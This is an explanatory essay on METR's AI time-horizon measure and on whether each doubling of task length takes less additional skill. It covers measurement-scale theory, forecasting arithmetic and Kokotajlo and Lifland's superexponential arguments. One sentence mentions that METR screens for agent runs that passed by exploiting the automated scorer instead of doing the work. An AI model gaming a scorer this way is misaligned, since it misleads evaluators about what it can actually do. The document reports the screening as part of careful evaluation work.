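# Whether Each Doubling of Task Length Demands Less Additional Skill from AI

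## What a task horizon is and what the question asks

A time horizon measures an AI agent's ability by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks it can complete. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a command line, to carry out a task over many steps. An agent with a time horizon of one hour should complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, more of the shorter ones and fewer of the longer ones. METR, a research non-profit, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and its chart of horizons against the release dates of AI models has become a common starting point for forecasts.

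Forecasters extend the chart to ask when AI will be able to do a month's work, or a year's. To do so, they have to decide whether doubling the horizon from one month to two takes as much additional skill as doubling it from one hour to two. Some believe the later doubling takes much less. One of the paper's main authors pointed out in a note METR published nine months later that, in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, changing this one assumption can move the arrival of the first "Automated Coder", an AI that could take over the programming at an AI company, anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

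### How METR measures a horizon

METR begins with a set of tasks, which numbered 228 in Time Horizon 1.1, the version it introduced in January 2026. Most are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest is identifying which of four file names belongs to a shell script, which takes a programmer about three seconds. Another, which takes about eight hours, is making a Python program much faster by using a graphics processor. Tasks in the original suite ranged from one second to 16 hours of human time, or nearly sixteen doublings, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

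In this debate, a month-long task means a month of connected work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up and finish in an hour. METR has in mind something more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

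METR measures the length of a task by paying professionals to do it and timing them. Each task usually gets about four human attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data by two statisticians at Berkeley. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to a single slow attempt than the ordinary average does. For example, successes of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours, while the ordinary average would give two and a half. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable times and relies on an expert's estimate. Measured times are especially scarce for long tasks. METR (2026) counted 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the new suite, and only five of them have measured human times.

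These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start each task with no prior knowledge of the project. METR therefore advises reading a "two-hour task" as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Somebody who already knew the project would probably be quicker.

Leaving out the failed human attempts also matters, but it affects the horizons more than their doubling time. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) included them in a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and got horizons 28 to 47% longer, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger professionals, which could bias the doubling time.

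The AI agents then attempt the same tasks, normally six times each. An automated scorer marks each run as a pass or a fail, and METR's reviewers look for runs that passed by exploiting the scorer instead of doing the work. The time an agent takes doesn't affect the result, though agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon measures task difficulty in units of human time.

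From the passes and fails METR fits a curve for each AI:

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here p is the probability that the AI completes a task, t is the task's length in human time, and h is the AI's 50% time horizon, in the same unit as t. The logarithm to base 2 counts doublings, so log₂ h − log₂ t is the number of doublings by which the task is shorter than the horizon. It is negative for a task longer than the horizon. The slope β measures how fast success falls as tasks lengthen. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability. Since σ(0) is one half, a task exactly as long as the horizon has a success rate of 50%. METR picks the h and β that best match the AI's record, giving less weight to tasks from large families of similar ones.

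The AI company Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives the model's horizon as about one hour at a 50% success rate and about 15 minutes at 80%. Fifteen minutes is two doublings short of an hour, so σ(2β) must equal 0.8. A probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, and 2β is the logarithm of those odds, so 2β = ln 4 (about 1.39) and β = ln 2 (about 0.69). With this value of β, the odds of success are h divided by t.

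| Task length | Distance from the one-hour horizon | Odds of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 5.9 doublings shorter | 60 to 1 | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 2 doublings shorter | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | none | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 2 doublings longer | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 8 hours | 3 doublings longer | 1 to 8 | 11% |

If the model's horizon rises to two hours and β stays the same, the odds of success double in every row. The eight-hour task goes from 1:8 to 1:4, and the 15-minute task from 4:1 to 8:1. On this curve, every doubling of the horizon doubles the odds, whether it starts from a minute or a month. This follows from METR's decision to enter human time as a logarithm, so it is not evidence about how much skill a doubling takes.

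The curve also leaves out much of the variation among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, attempted the suite's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It passed about a third of them every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. A task's length evidently does not determine by itself how hard the task is for an AI. METR does not claim much precision for any one horizon either. It gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, a range of about three and a half doublings. These figures are all for software and research tasks. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight.

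By the spring of 2026 the best models were nearly too capable for the suite to measure. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The claim about long tasks mostly concerns tasks that take weeks or months, so almost all of it was still beyond the suite's reliable range. In November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Another second-hand account, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*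 (Faisal, 2026), puts the time horizons of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about one working week. If that is right, the measurements now reach the shortest tasks in the disputed range.

### The shapes of growth

Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 and probably faster recently. Exponential growth means each doubling takes as long as the one before, which appears as a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, such as METR's. Growth is superexponential if each doubling takes less time than the last, which bends the line upward, and subexponential if each takes more, which flattens it.

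Small departures from the straight line are hard to see at first but become large later. Suppose the next doubling takes seven months. Three doublings then take 21 months if every doubling takes the same time, 19 months if each takes 10% less time than the last, and 23 months if each takes 10% more. Confidence intervals like the one for Claude Opus 4.5 are too wide to tell these cases apart reliably. Ten doublings, enough to go from one hour to about six months of work, would take 70, 46 and 112 months respectively.

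METR does not impose any of these shapes when it measures a horizon. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR fits the success curves without using release dates, so the roughly straight line is an observation.

How horizons grow over time is a separate question from how much new skill each doubling takes. Growth could speed up because AI companies spend more money, or because AI systems help with the research, even if every doubling took as much new skill as the last. Each doubling could also take less new skill than the last while the trend stayed straight, if skill became slower to acquire. To infer one from the other, a forecaster needs a view on how fast skill accumulates.

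### The claim, and a comparison that misleads

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, argues that an agent needs few new skills to go from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks, but far more to go from six-minute tasks to one-hour tasks. When METR's paper appeared, he initially guessed that each doubling of task length would take about 10% less calendar time than the last.

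*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, claims that the gap in difficulty between one-month and two-month tasks is smaller than the gap between one-day and two-day tasks. It also estimates that going from one-week to one-year tasks is about twice as easy as going from one-hour to one-week tasks. These judgements went into a forecast of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", which Epoch AI describes as a system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, only much faster and more cheaply.

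On LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate has taken place, the claim is called inherent superexponentiality. It is the claim that going from one-week to ten-week tasks takes less additional skill than going from one-hour to ten-hour tasks. The word "inherent" excludes any speed-up that comes from AI systems doing a substantial part of AI research. The claim requires only that horizons start to outpace an exponential at some level of capability, so an exponential trend so far would not refute it.

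AI needed years to get from one-minute tasks to one-hour tasks, but an AI that can work for a week will probably not need years more before it can work for a month. This is because the second jump contains fewer doublings, not because longer tasks need fewer new skills. Going from one minute to one hour is a factor of 60, or 5.9 doublings. METR counts a week as 40 working hours and a month as about 167, so going from one to the other is a factor of 4.2, or about 2.1 doublings. If every doubling always took seven months, the first jump would take about 41 months and the second about 14.

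The unit names are misleading because going from a minute to an hour and going from a week to a month both sound like one step, but the steps are different sizes. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute. The same increase from one week gives 2,400 working hours, which is more than fourteen months. With that comparison, the claim is much less obvious. An AI that can do a week of connected work may well be able to do a month of it soon afterwards, but it is less clear that it could soon do a fourteen-month project.

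The versions from Kokotajlo, *AI 2027* and LessWrong all come through this check, since they compare equal or nearly equal ratios.

| Version | Earlier jump | Doublings | Later jump | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 6 minutes to 1 hour | 3.3 | 1 day to 10 days | 3.3 |
| *AI 2027*, single doubling | 1 day to 2 days | 1 | 1 month to 2 months | 1 |
| *AI 2027*, wide span | 1 hour to 1 week | 5.3 | 1 week to 1 year | 5.6 |
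| LessWrong | 1 hour to 10 hours | 3.3 | 1 week to 10 weeks | 3.3 |
| Loose comparison | 1 minute to 1 hour | 5.9 | 1 week to 1 month | 2.1 |

In the wide-span version from *AI 2027*, the later jump contains slightly more doublings than the earlier one, taking a year as about 2,000 working hours. If the later jump is still only half as hard, then each doubling beyond one week is, on average, a little less than half as hard as each doubling before it, which is a strong and definite claim.

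Let S(h) be the skill an agent needs for a horizon of h. Going from h to 2h then takes S(2h) − S(h) more skill, and the claim is that this difference shrinks as h grows. If it stays constant, every doubling takes the same additional skill, and if it grows, long tasks are harder to reach than their length suggests. The difference could also rise over one range of lengths and fall over another, in which case evidence from tasks that take minutes or hours might be a poor guide to tasks that take months.

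### Yardsticks for added skill

S still has no unit. People who argue about the claim have at least four units in mind, often without saying which, and the answer can depend on the choice.

The unit closest to what AI developers pay for is effective compute, the computation used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a new method reaches the same result with half the computation, developers get twice as much effective compute from the same amount of computation. Suppose, with invented figures, that they needed four times as much effective compute to extend the horizon from one hour to two hours, but only three times as much to extend it from one month to two months. The later doubling would then take a smaller proportional increase, and the claim would be true as measured by effective compute.

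Latent ability is a score that statisticians infer from which tasks, of varying difficulty, a model passes and fails. On METR's own curve the score is log₂ h, so every doubling adds exactly one unit by construction, and the curve cannot test the claim that later doublings demand less additional skill. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated from the results how human time converts into difficulty for an AI. They found the conversion nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. By their estimate, raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less additional ability than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are a factor of ten. This is the opposite of what the claim predicts, but it concerns minutes and hours, and the claim's defenders care mainly about days and months.

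Kokotajlo's version requires counting separate skills. It is probably the most intuitive of the four and the hardest to use. The count depends on how finely one divides skills, so planning might be one skill or twenty. Skills also come in degrees, so a longer task might require more of a skill the agent already has rather than a new one.

Calendar time is the easiest to observe, and a forecaster eventually needs a date. But the time between two doublings depends on budgets, the number of researchers and their tools, as well as on how hard the second doubling is.

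Anthropic's recent models show how these measures can diverge. METR spent eleven weeks investigating the company's research and published its findings in November 2026. It used Anthropic's variant of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found the scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A ten-point gain on the index still represents the same increase in latent ability, but it now takes little more than half as long as it used to.

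It is less clear whether the effective compute needed for a ten-point gain changed. METR was confident that training compute had not begun to grow faster, and it attributed most of the speed-up to AI systems helping with the work. If they helped by finding better algorithms, effective compute did grow faster, and ten points may have taken as much of it as ever. The shorter time between later points therefore doesn't show that they were easier to gain, since Anthropic may simply have had more help.

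## How the choice of difficulty scale changes the shape of a trend

Comparing the skill that two doublings demand requires a difficulty scale, a rule that gives each task length a number so that differences between the numbers represent amounts of added skill. The simplest rule is to count doublings, which makes each one worth one unit, but the square root or the square of that count would also give a scale. Pass/fail results can't determine which scale is right, because they show which tasks are harder and which models are better, but not by how much. Past progress looks steady on the scale that counts doublings, slowing on the square-root scale, and accelerating on the squared scale, so extending the trend gives a different forecast on each.

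### Order and distance

A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated for seven years whether it is possible to measure a sensation such as loudness, and failed to agree. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) proposed that any consistent rule for assigning numbers to things counts as measurement. But different rules produce different kinds of scale, and the kind of scale determines what one can conclude from the numbers.

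On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers means anything. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals. A mineral that scratches another gets a higher number, but the scratch doesn't show how much harder it is. Numbering three minerals 1, 2 and 3 is no better than numbering them 1, 10 and 11.

On an interval scale, equal differences represent equal amounts. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30 because each corresponds to the same expansion in volume. The zero point and the size of a degree are conventions. Converting to Fahrenheit, which multiplies every reading by one constant and adds another, changes only these conventions and keeps equal steps equal. Squaring the readings would make the steps unequal. Under Stevens's test, a scale that serves its purpose just as well after its values are squared or cubed is not an interval scale.

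A two-hour task takes a human twice as long as a one-hour task, but it isn't necessarily twice as hard for an AI. Going from one hour to two also may not add the same amount of difficulty as going from one month to two. Task length only roughly ranks tasks by how hard they are for an AI, since GPT-5 always passed some tasks of about two hours and always failed others.

METR's success curve does not supply the missing distances either. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the slope β is about ln 2, and with that value the formula p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)) simplifies to

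p = h / (h + t)

In the first version, ability is log₂ h, so raising the horizon h from one hour to two adds one unit. In the second, ability is h itself. If h is measured in minutes, the same step adds 60 units, and going from one working month to two adds about 10,000. Both versions predict the same success rate on every task, so no test result could favour one over the other.

This works for any relabelling that keeps the order. Let θ be a model's ability and δ a task's difficulty, both in doublings. Choose any increasing function f, and replace θ by θ′ = f(θ) and δ by δ′ = f(δ). The curve becomes

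p = σ(β(f⁻¹(θ′) − f⁻¹(δ′)))

where f⁻¹ undoes f. Every probability is the same as before, and so is the ranking of models and tasks. Only the distances have changed, and the debate is about distances.

### One record, three forecasts

Suppose AI companies release one model a year for five years, with horizons of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 minutes. These horizons are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 doublings above the first, so they form a straight line on METR's chart. The table converts them to two other scales.

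| Horizon | Doublings | Skill = √doublings | Gain over last year | Skill = doublings² | Gain over last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0 | 0 | | 0 | |
| 4 minutes | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 4 | 4 |
| 16 minutes | 4 | 2.00 | 0.59 | 16 | 12 |
| 64 minutes | 6 | 2.45 | 0.45 | 36 | 20 |
| 256 minutes | 8 | 2.83 | 0.38 | 64 | 28 |

On the square-root scale, later doublings take less additional skill, as people who expect long tasks to come easily would predict. The first doubling takes one unit and the ninth would take 0.17. But yearly skill gains on this scale also shrank, from 1.41 units to 0.38. On the squared scale, the first doubling again takes one unit, but the ninth would take 17, and yearly skill gains grew sevenfold.

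Now suppose that a forecaster expects skill to keep growing by the same amount as in the last year. On the square-root scale, the next model has a skill of 2.83 + 0.38 = 3.21. Squaring that gives 10.3 doublings, or 2.3 more than the fifth model. The same calculation for two more years, and for the other scales, gives:

| Scale | Doublings added in each of the next three years | Horizon after three years |
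|---|---|---|
| √doublings | 2.3, 2.6, 2.9 (superexponential) | about 900 hours, over five working months |
| Doublings | 2, 2, 2 (exponential) | about 270 hours, seven working weeks |
| Doublings² | 1.6, 1.4, 1.2 (subexponential) | about 77 hours, two working weeks |

The longest of these horizons is nearly twelve times the shortest, although the forecaster used the same five data points and the same rule each time.

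The bend in the forecast comes from assuming that skill will grow steadily from now on, as measured on one particular scale. Changing the scale alone does not produce it. A forecaster who used the square-root scale but expected skill gains to keep shrinking in the same pattern, to 0.33, 0.30 and 0.28, would again predict two doublings a year.

If the horizon trend has been straight on a log scale while each doubling took less additional skill than the last, then skill growth was slowing. Anyone who predicts faster horizon growth because doublings get easier therefore has to explain why that slowing would now stop. The prediction is harder to defend if skill is measured by effective compute, which has recently grown by a roughly constant factor each year. Skill growth by that measure did not slow, so a straight trend would mean that doublings have not been getting easier so far.

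One way around the constraint is to say that the easing starts only at longer tasks. Suppose each doubling takes one unit of skill up to the tenth, at about 17 hours, and half a unit after that. On that assumption, the five models gained exactly two units a year. Another year at that pace brings the horizon to 17 hours, still on the straight line, and after that it grows by four doublings a year instead of two. Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague at the AI Futures Project, holds roughly this view. He expects substantial easing somewhere between tasks that take weeks and tasks that take months. His position is consistent, but it needs evidence other than the trend on short tasks, which would look the same whether he is right or wrong.

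### A measured trend that depends on the scale

Economists have faced the same problem with school tests. Several studies had found that the gap in reading scores between black and white children in the United States widens over the first years of school. Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, asked whether this widening depended on the choice of scale.

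In their working paper, Bond and Lang (2012) illustrate the worry with a test of three skills that people learn in a fixed order: reading and writing English, reading and writing Latin, and conversing fluently in Latin. A natural 0-to-3 score treats the step from literacy in Latin to fluent conversation as equal to the step from illiteracy to literacy in English, but nothing in the test results supports that.

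They then took real reading scores and searched for order-preserving changes of scale that would make the gap grow as little or as much as possible. They measured the gap in standard deviations, that is, relative to how widely scores spread within a grade. For one of their two data sets they found:

| Scale | Gap in kindergarten | Gap in third grade |
|---|---|---|
| Published scale | 0.25 | 0.61 |
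| Scale that minimises growth | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Scale that maximises growth | 0.12 | 0.64 |

None of the other scales reverses the published order of any two children, yet the gap more than doubles on one scale and nearly vanishes on another. Bond and Lang consider these two extreme scales implausible because they are almost step functions, with sudden jumps between long stretches where scores barely differ. For their second data set, they therefore allowed only smooth changes to the scale. The gap there grew from 0.40 to about 0.75 on the published scale, but the growth could still be as small as 0.05 or as large as 0.62, depending on the scale.

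The scale had so much influence partly because the children's scores rose so far between kindergarten and third grade. In the second data set, about 95% of children starting kindergarten scored below the lowest third-grade score. A change of scale could therefore stretch the range of third-grade scores while hardly affecting the range of kindergarten scores. Similarly, early AI models failed nearly all tasks longer than a few minutes, and recent ones pass nearly all tasks that take a few minutes, so someone can change the spacing of the long tasks without changing what the early models' results seem to show.

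Claims about who is ahead tend to survive a change of scale much better than claims about whether a gap is growing. For example, Bond and Lang found a substantial gap in third grade on the published scale and on every smooth rescaling they tried for the second data set. "Later models have longer horizons" is a claim about who is ahead, but "later doublings take less skill" compares distances at two places on the scale, so it depends on the choice of scale as much as the claim that the gap widens.

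### Whether test results can supply equal steps

Psychometricians, who study how to design and analyse tests, have tried to derive a scale with equal steps from the test results themselves. They usually model the chance of a correct answer as an S-shaped curve that rises with ability. Each question has a difficulty, which is where its curve sits on the ability scale, and a slope, which is how steeply the curve rises there.

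Lord (1974), in *The 'Ability' Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory*, examined six sets of test data and found that harder questions tended to have steeper curves. He removed the pattern by choosing a different ability scale. Stretching the upper end of the scale spreads the curves of the hard questions over more units, so they rise less steeply. The link between difficulty and slope was therefore partly a product of the units. Similarly, if AI agents' success fell off more gently among long tasks, the cause might be the tasks themselves, or it might be that counting doublings spaces those tasks too widely.

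The Rasch model gives every question the same slope, so the chance of success depends only on ability minus difficulty. METR's curve is similar, except that METR sets each task's difficulty in advance from how long humans take and gives each AI its own slope. Some psychometricians hold that when the Rasch model fits the data, it yields an interval scale.

Their case draws on the theory of additive conjoint measurement, which shows how comparisons of order can, under strict conditions, establish equal steps for two quantities at once. Suppose that replacing model A with model B raises the chance of success as much as replacing a hard task with a medium one. Suppose also that equivalences like this hold whichever models and tasks one starts with. Then the gap in ability between A and B matches the gap in difficulty between the two tasks, and one can add such gaps together to measure larger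 ones.

Kyngdon argued that psychometricians were wrong to count the Rasch model as measurement of this kind. A reply, *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008), concedes that fitting the model does not automatically produce such a scale, but maintains that it could in principle. In practice, the conditions concern exact probabilities of success, which nobody observes. METR normally has six pass-or-fail results for each AI on each task, too few to tell a 60% chance of success from a 75% one. Another S-shaped curve might fit the same results about as well but space the abilities differently.

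Even a perfect fit would not settle which difficulty scale to use. *Measurement Scale in the Rasch Model* describes the usual criterion, which is that the unit was arbitrary if a model still fits after a change of scale, and that the data favour the original unit if the fit gets worse. The formula p = h/(h + t) is the Rasch curve written with a ratio instead of a difference, so it fits exactly as well as the logarithmic version. The fit therefore can't determine whether to compare difficulties by differences in doublings or by ratios of minutes. Each doubling multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, but doublings needn't all take developers the same effort.

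Michell's more basic objection, in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008), is that psychometrics assumes mental attributes are quantities without seriously testing this, and almost without noticing that it is a hypothesis. If he is right, and the same is true of AI, levels of skill might have an order but no distances between them. It would then make no sense to ask whether going from one-month to two-month tasks takes less added skill than going from one-hour to two-hour tasks, until someone replaced "skill" with something measurable, such as effective compute.

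### Human time and difficulty in itself

The scales discussed so far differ in how they space tasks. If a scale's unit depends on what humans can do, the scale can also reach a limit at one end while the ability it measures keeps growing as before.

For example, one could rate a chess program by how long a grandmaster would have to think about each move to beat it. As programs improved, that time would have risen fairly steadily until shortly after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, then gone to infinity, because no amount of thinking would have been enough. A direct measure of playing strength would show no unusual change at that point.

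Some invented numbers show how a smooth improvement can produce the jump. Suppose that a grandmaster who thinks for m minutes per move plays at a strength of 3,000 − 300/m rating points. More thinking always helps, but the grandmaster never reaches 3,000. A program starts at 2,700 points and gains 75 a year. The grandmaster needs one minute per move to match it at first, then 1 minute 20 seconds, 2 minutes and 4 minutes in the next three years. The year after that, the program reaches 3,000 points, and no amount of thinking is enough. The program improved by the same amount every year, but the thinking time needed to match it grew superexponentially.

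Time horizons have a similar ambiguity. On the human-relative reading, a task's length is the time that successful humans need for it. The other reading treats length as a stand-in for intrinsic difficulty, such as how many steps or subtasks the task contains. Lifland has found that people who disagree about horizon growth often have different readings in mind. An infinite horizon sounds absurd on the intrinsic reading, since some task will presumably always be too hard even for a very capable AI. On the human-relative reading, an AI with an infinite horizon only has to succeed often enough at everything humans can do, because tasks beyond all humans have no human time and so don't count.

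Lifland uses the human-relative reading, partly because he has not seen a precise definition of intrinsic difficulty and partly because METR's data consist of human times. He also adds two requirements that METR's measure lacks. The AI must finish as quickly as the median person who does similar work at the AI company, and it must use no larger a share of the company's computing power than the share of programmers the task would occupy. Without limits like these, an AI could reach a long horizon by spending far more on a task than any human team would.

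On the intrinsic reading, the chess case counts against superexponential growth in ability, because only the thinking time rose sharply. On the human-relative reading, it supports superexponential growth in horizons, but that growth partly reflects where human performance levels off. Such growth is legitimate evidence for forecasting when AI will overtake human programmers, but weaker evidence about how much more an AI will be able to do after that.

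### The argument from an infinite horizon

Kokotajlo asks people to imagine an AI that almost always succeeds at tasks that take professionals ten years but can't do tasks that take them 160 years. He finds it hard to believe that closing the gap would take four more doublings and perhaps another two years of progress. At some point, he argues, an AI that can do very long tasks can do tasks of any length. METR's 2025 paper made the same point in one paragraph, but a co-author explained that the team left the idea out of its forecasts because it would have been too speculative for an academic paper.

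Lifland gives a fuller version of this argument. Human programmers are probably not near the limit of what is possible, so developers will eventually build an AI that is better than humans at programming tasks of every length. If a task's length is the time a human needs to do it, this AI's horizon is infinite, because there is no length at which it starts to fail. If developers can build it with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must go from finite to infinite by the time compute reaches that amount. Exponential growth can't do that, because any finite number of doublings gives a finite result, so growth must become superexponential before then.

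An AI could be better than humans at tasks of every length and still have a finite time horizon. METR sets a task's length using only successful human attempts, so the length doesn't reflect how many people failed, which is a problem for very ambitious tasks. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, after many skilled mathematicians had failed. METR's rule would make it a seven-year task, although hardly any mathematician could have done it in seven years or even in a lifetime. On tasks like this, an AI might succeed 20% of the time and beat every human expert, yet miss the 50% success rate that the horizon requires.

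Lifland has considered this. As tasks lengthen, the success rate of such an AI might stay level or rise, it might fall but flatten out above the threshold, or it might fall below the threshold. He thinks the last of these much less likely than the others, but doesn't rule it out. To test his intuition he imagines human programmers who work 100 times as fast as normal. In the time an ordinary programmer needs for one attempt, they can make 100. If an ordinary attempt succeeds with probability q, and the programmers can tell when they have succeeded, their chance of at least one success is

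1 − (1 − q)¹⁰⁰

This exceeds 80%, the threshold Lifland uses, once q is above 1.6%. With programmers a million times as fast, q only has to exceed about 1.6 in a million. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that success is easy to recognise, and neither is obviously true of a ten-year project. It also requires q to stay above some minimum however long the task is. If q keeps falling towards zero as tasks lengthen, any fixed speed-up still gives a finite horizon.

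Another objection is that the argument is circular. It assumes that developers will reach superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at practically everything, and infers that horizon growth must speed up. One could equally start from the exponential trend and conclude that the current path doesn't lead to superintelligence. The critic, writing on LessWrong, added that a superintelligence might have a horizon of thousands, millions or billions of years, which exponential growth could eventually reach.

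Lifland answers the last point by estimating, without using horizons, how much effective compute superintelligence will take, and then guessing its horizon at, say, a million years. He expects that no exponential close to the past data would reach that horizon by the time that much compute is available. But a million working years is only about 27 doublings beyond 16 hours, which would take about 16 years at seven months per doubling, or nine years at four months. His answer therefore works for people who already expect superintelligence sooner than that, while someone who expects it in the 2040s can keep the exponential.

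The argument also gives no reason to expect earlier dates, even if one accepts it. Another critic, replying to Kokotajlo, distinguished two reasons for predicting a speed-up. A forecaster might know of a mechanism that will make progress faster, which would bring the dates forward. Or the forecaster might believe that AGI, an AI as capable as human professionals, will arrive, notice that an exponential never reaches infinity, and conclude that the trend must bend. This second line of reasoning assumes that AGI will arrive, so it can't also be evidence that AGI will come soon. If anything, it should push the date back for people who had thought a ten-year horizon would be enough, because it adds a requirement.

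It also doesn't establish when the bend begins. Suppose that horizons follow the old exponential multiplied by 1/(1 − u), where u runs from 0 today to 1 at the level of effective compute where the horizon becomes infinite. Halfway there, horizons are twice as long as the exponential predicts, or one doubling above it. At 90% of the way, they are 10 times as long, or about 3.3 doublings above it. Horizons could therefore stay close to the exponential, which is a straight line on a log scale, for most of that range and still become infinite at the end.

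Lifland concedes that growth might stay close to exponential until shortly before the critical level, but his best guess is that such a sharp transition is unlikely and that growth will speed up earlier. That guess is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the infinite horizon. He bases it on a separate argument about the skills that long tasks require. Kokotajlo moved in the same direction after the exchange on LessWrong. He became less confident in the conceptual argument and more interested in whether going from one hour to ten hours is inherently harder than going from one year to ten years.

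### What could justify one scale over another

One could choose a scale on which multiplying effective compute by a fixed factor always adds the same number of units. Lifland guesses that the Epoch Capabilities Index has this property and that horizons do not. If he is right, the claim that each doubling of task length demands less additional skill becomes the claim that each doubling requires a smaller multiple of effective compute, which people can check. This is probably the most useful choice of scale for forecasting, but nobody observes effective compute directly. Someone has to estimate how much each improvement in algorithms was worth, and an error in that estimate would stretch or shrink the scale.

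Another candidate is the scale on which every AI's success curve has the same shape, so that a better model's curve is an older model's curve shifted toward harder tasks. Lord's change of scale did something similar for exam questions. Comparing success rates with log time can test whether a scale of doublings has this property, but only over lengths where AIs have both passed and failed a fair number of tasks. Even a scale with this property would not measure how hard it is to produce each shift.

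Forecasters could also pick the scale that predicts best. Bond and Lang (2012) tried this with reading scores, choosing the scale on which an early test best predicted a later one. In their first data set, this raised the correlation between the two tests only from 0.32 to 0.35, but the racial gap, which grew from 0.25 to 0.61 on the published scale, shrank from 0.24 to 0.19 on the new one. Two scales can therefore predict almost equally well and show opposite trends. In their second data set, the gap still grew by third grade on the scale chosen this way. In later work, Bond and Lang tied test scores to adult outcomes instead, which gives the units a meaning outside the test. A forecaster could likewise tie horizons to how much an AI speeds up research, but that would measure how useful a doubling is rather than how hard it is to reach.

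Predicting the fifth model's horizon from the first four does little to distinguish the scales in the five-model example. If the skill gain from the third model to the fourth repeats, the square-root scale predicts 339 minutes and the squared scale predicts 179, compared with a true figure of 256. Both are wrong by less than a factor of 1.5, which is well within the uncertainty of METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5. Counting doublings gives exactly 256, but so does the scale on which each doubling takes less additional skill after 17 hours. Testing which of those two predicts better would require models with horizons beyond 17 hours.

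## The argument that long tasks need few new skills

In a March 2025 comment on METR's first paper about time horizons, Kokotajlo explained why he expects later doublings to take fewer new skills. The comment also contained the separate argument from an infinite horizon. If long tasks need few new skills, progress could speed up well before AI overtakes human professionals.

### Kokotajlo's count of missing skills

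The argument has four premises:

1. If an AI can do tasks up to some length but not beyond it, it lacks a skill that longer tasks usually need and shorter ones don't.
2. Humans have only a finite number of skills that AIs lack.
3. Many of these skills are already necessary for short tasks, a fair number become necessary at medium lengths, and only a few become necessary at long ones. Kokotajlo guesses that new ones run out at around a few years.
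4. AIs gain skills at a constant rate.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first tenfold increase in task length requires 40 new skills, that each later tenfold increase requires half as many as the one before, and that AIs gain ten skills a year.

| Increase in horizon | New skills | Years needed | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes to 1 hour | 40 | 4 | 14 |
| 1 hour to 10 hours | 20 | 2 | 7.2 |
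| 10 hours to 100 hours | 10 | 1 | 3.6 |
| 100 hours to 1,000 hours | 5 | 0.5 | 1.8 |

The horizon takes seven and a half years to grow from six minutes to 1,000 hours (about six working months), and more than half of that time is spent reaching one hour. If each tenfold increase kept taking half as long as the one before, all further increases together would take only another six months, so the horizon would become infinite after eight years.

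Kokotajlo's count leaves out rising costs and any help AI systems give with research, neither of which affects how many skills a long task needs.

The argument assumes that each doubling of task length requires fewer new skills than the last. This is the same as claiming that each doubling demands less additional skill, if additional skill is measured by the number of new skills. The assumption that AI gains skills at a constant rate only turns this claim into a forecast.

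### Objections to the premises

AIs rarely lack a skill altogether. One commenter suggested that AIs might improve at many skills from 50% of the human level to 60%, then 70%, and eventually 200% or 300%, without ever acquiring a new one. Kokotajlo agreed that this is the normal case, but thought it made the argument more complicated without changing its conclusion. A reader replied that he couldn't see how the argument still held.

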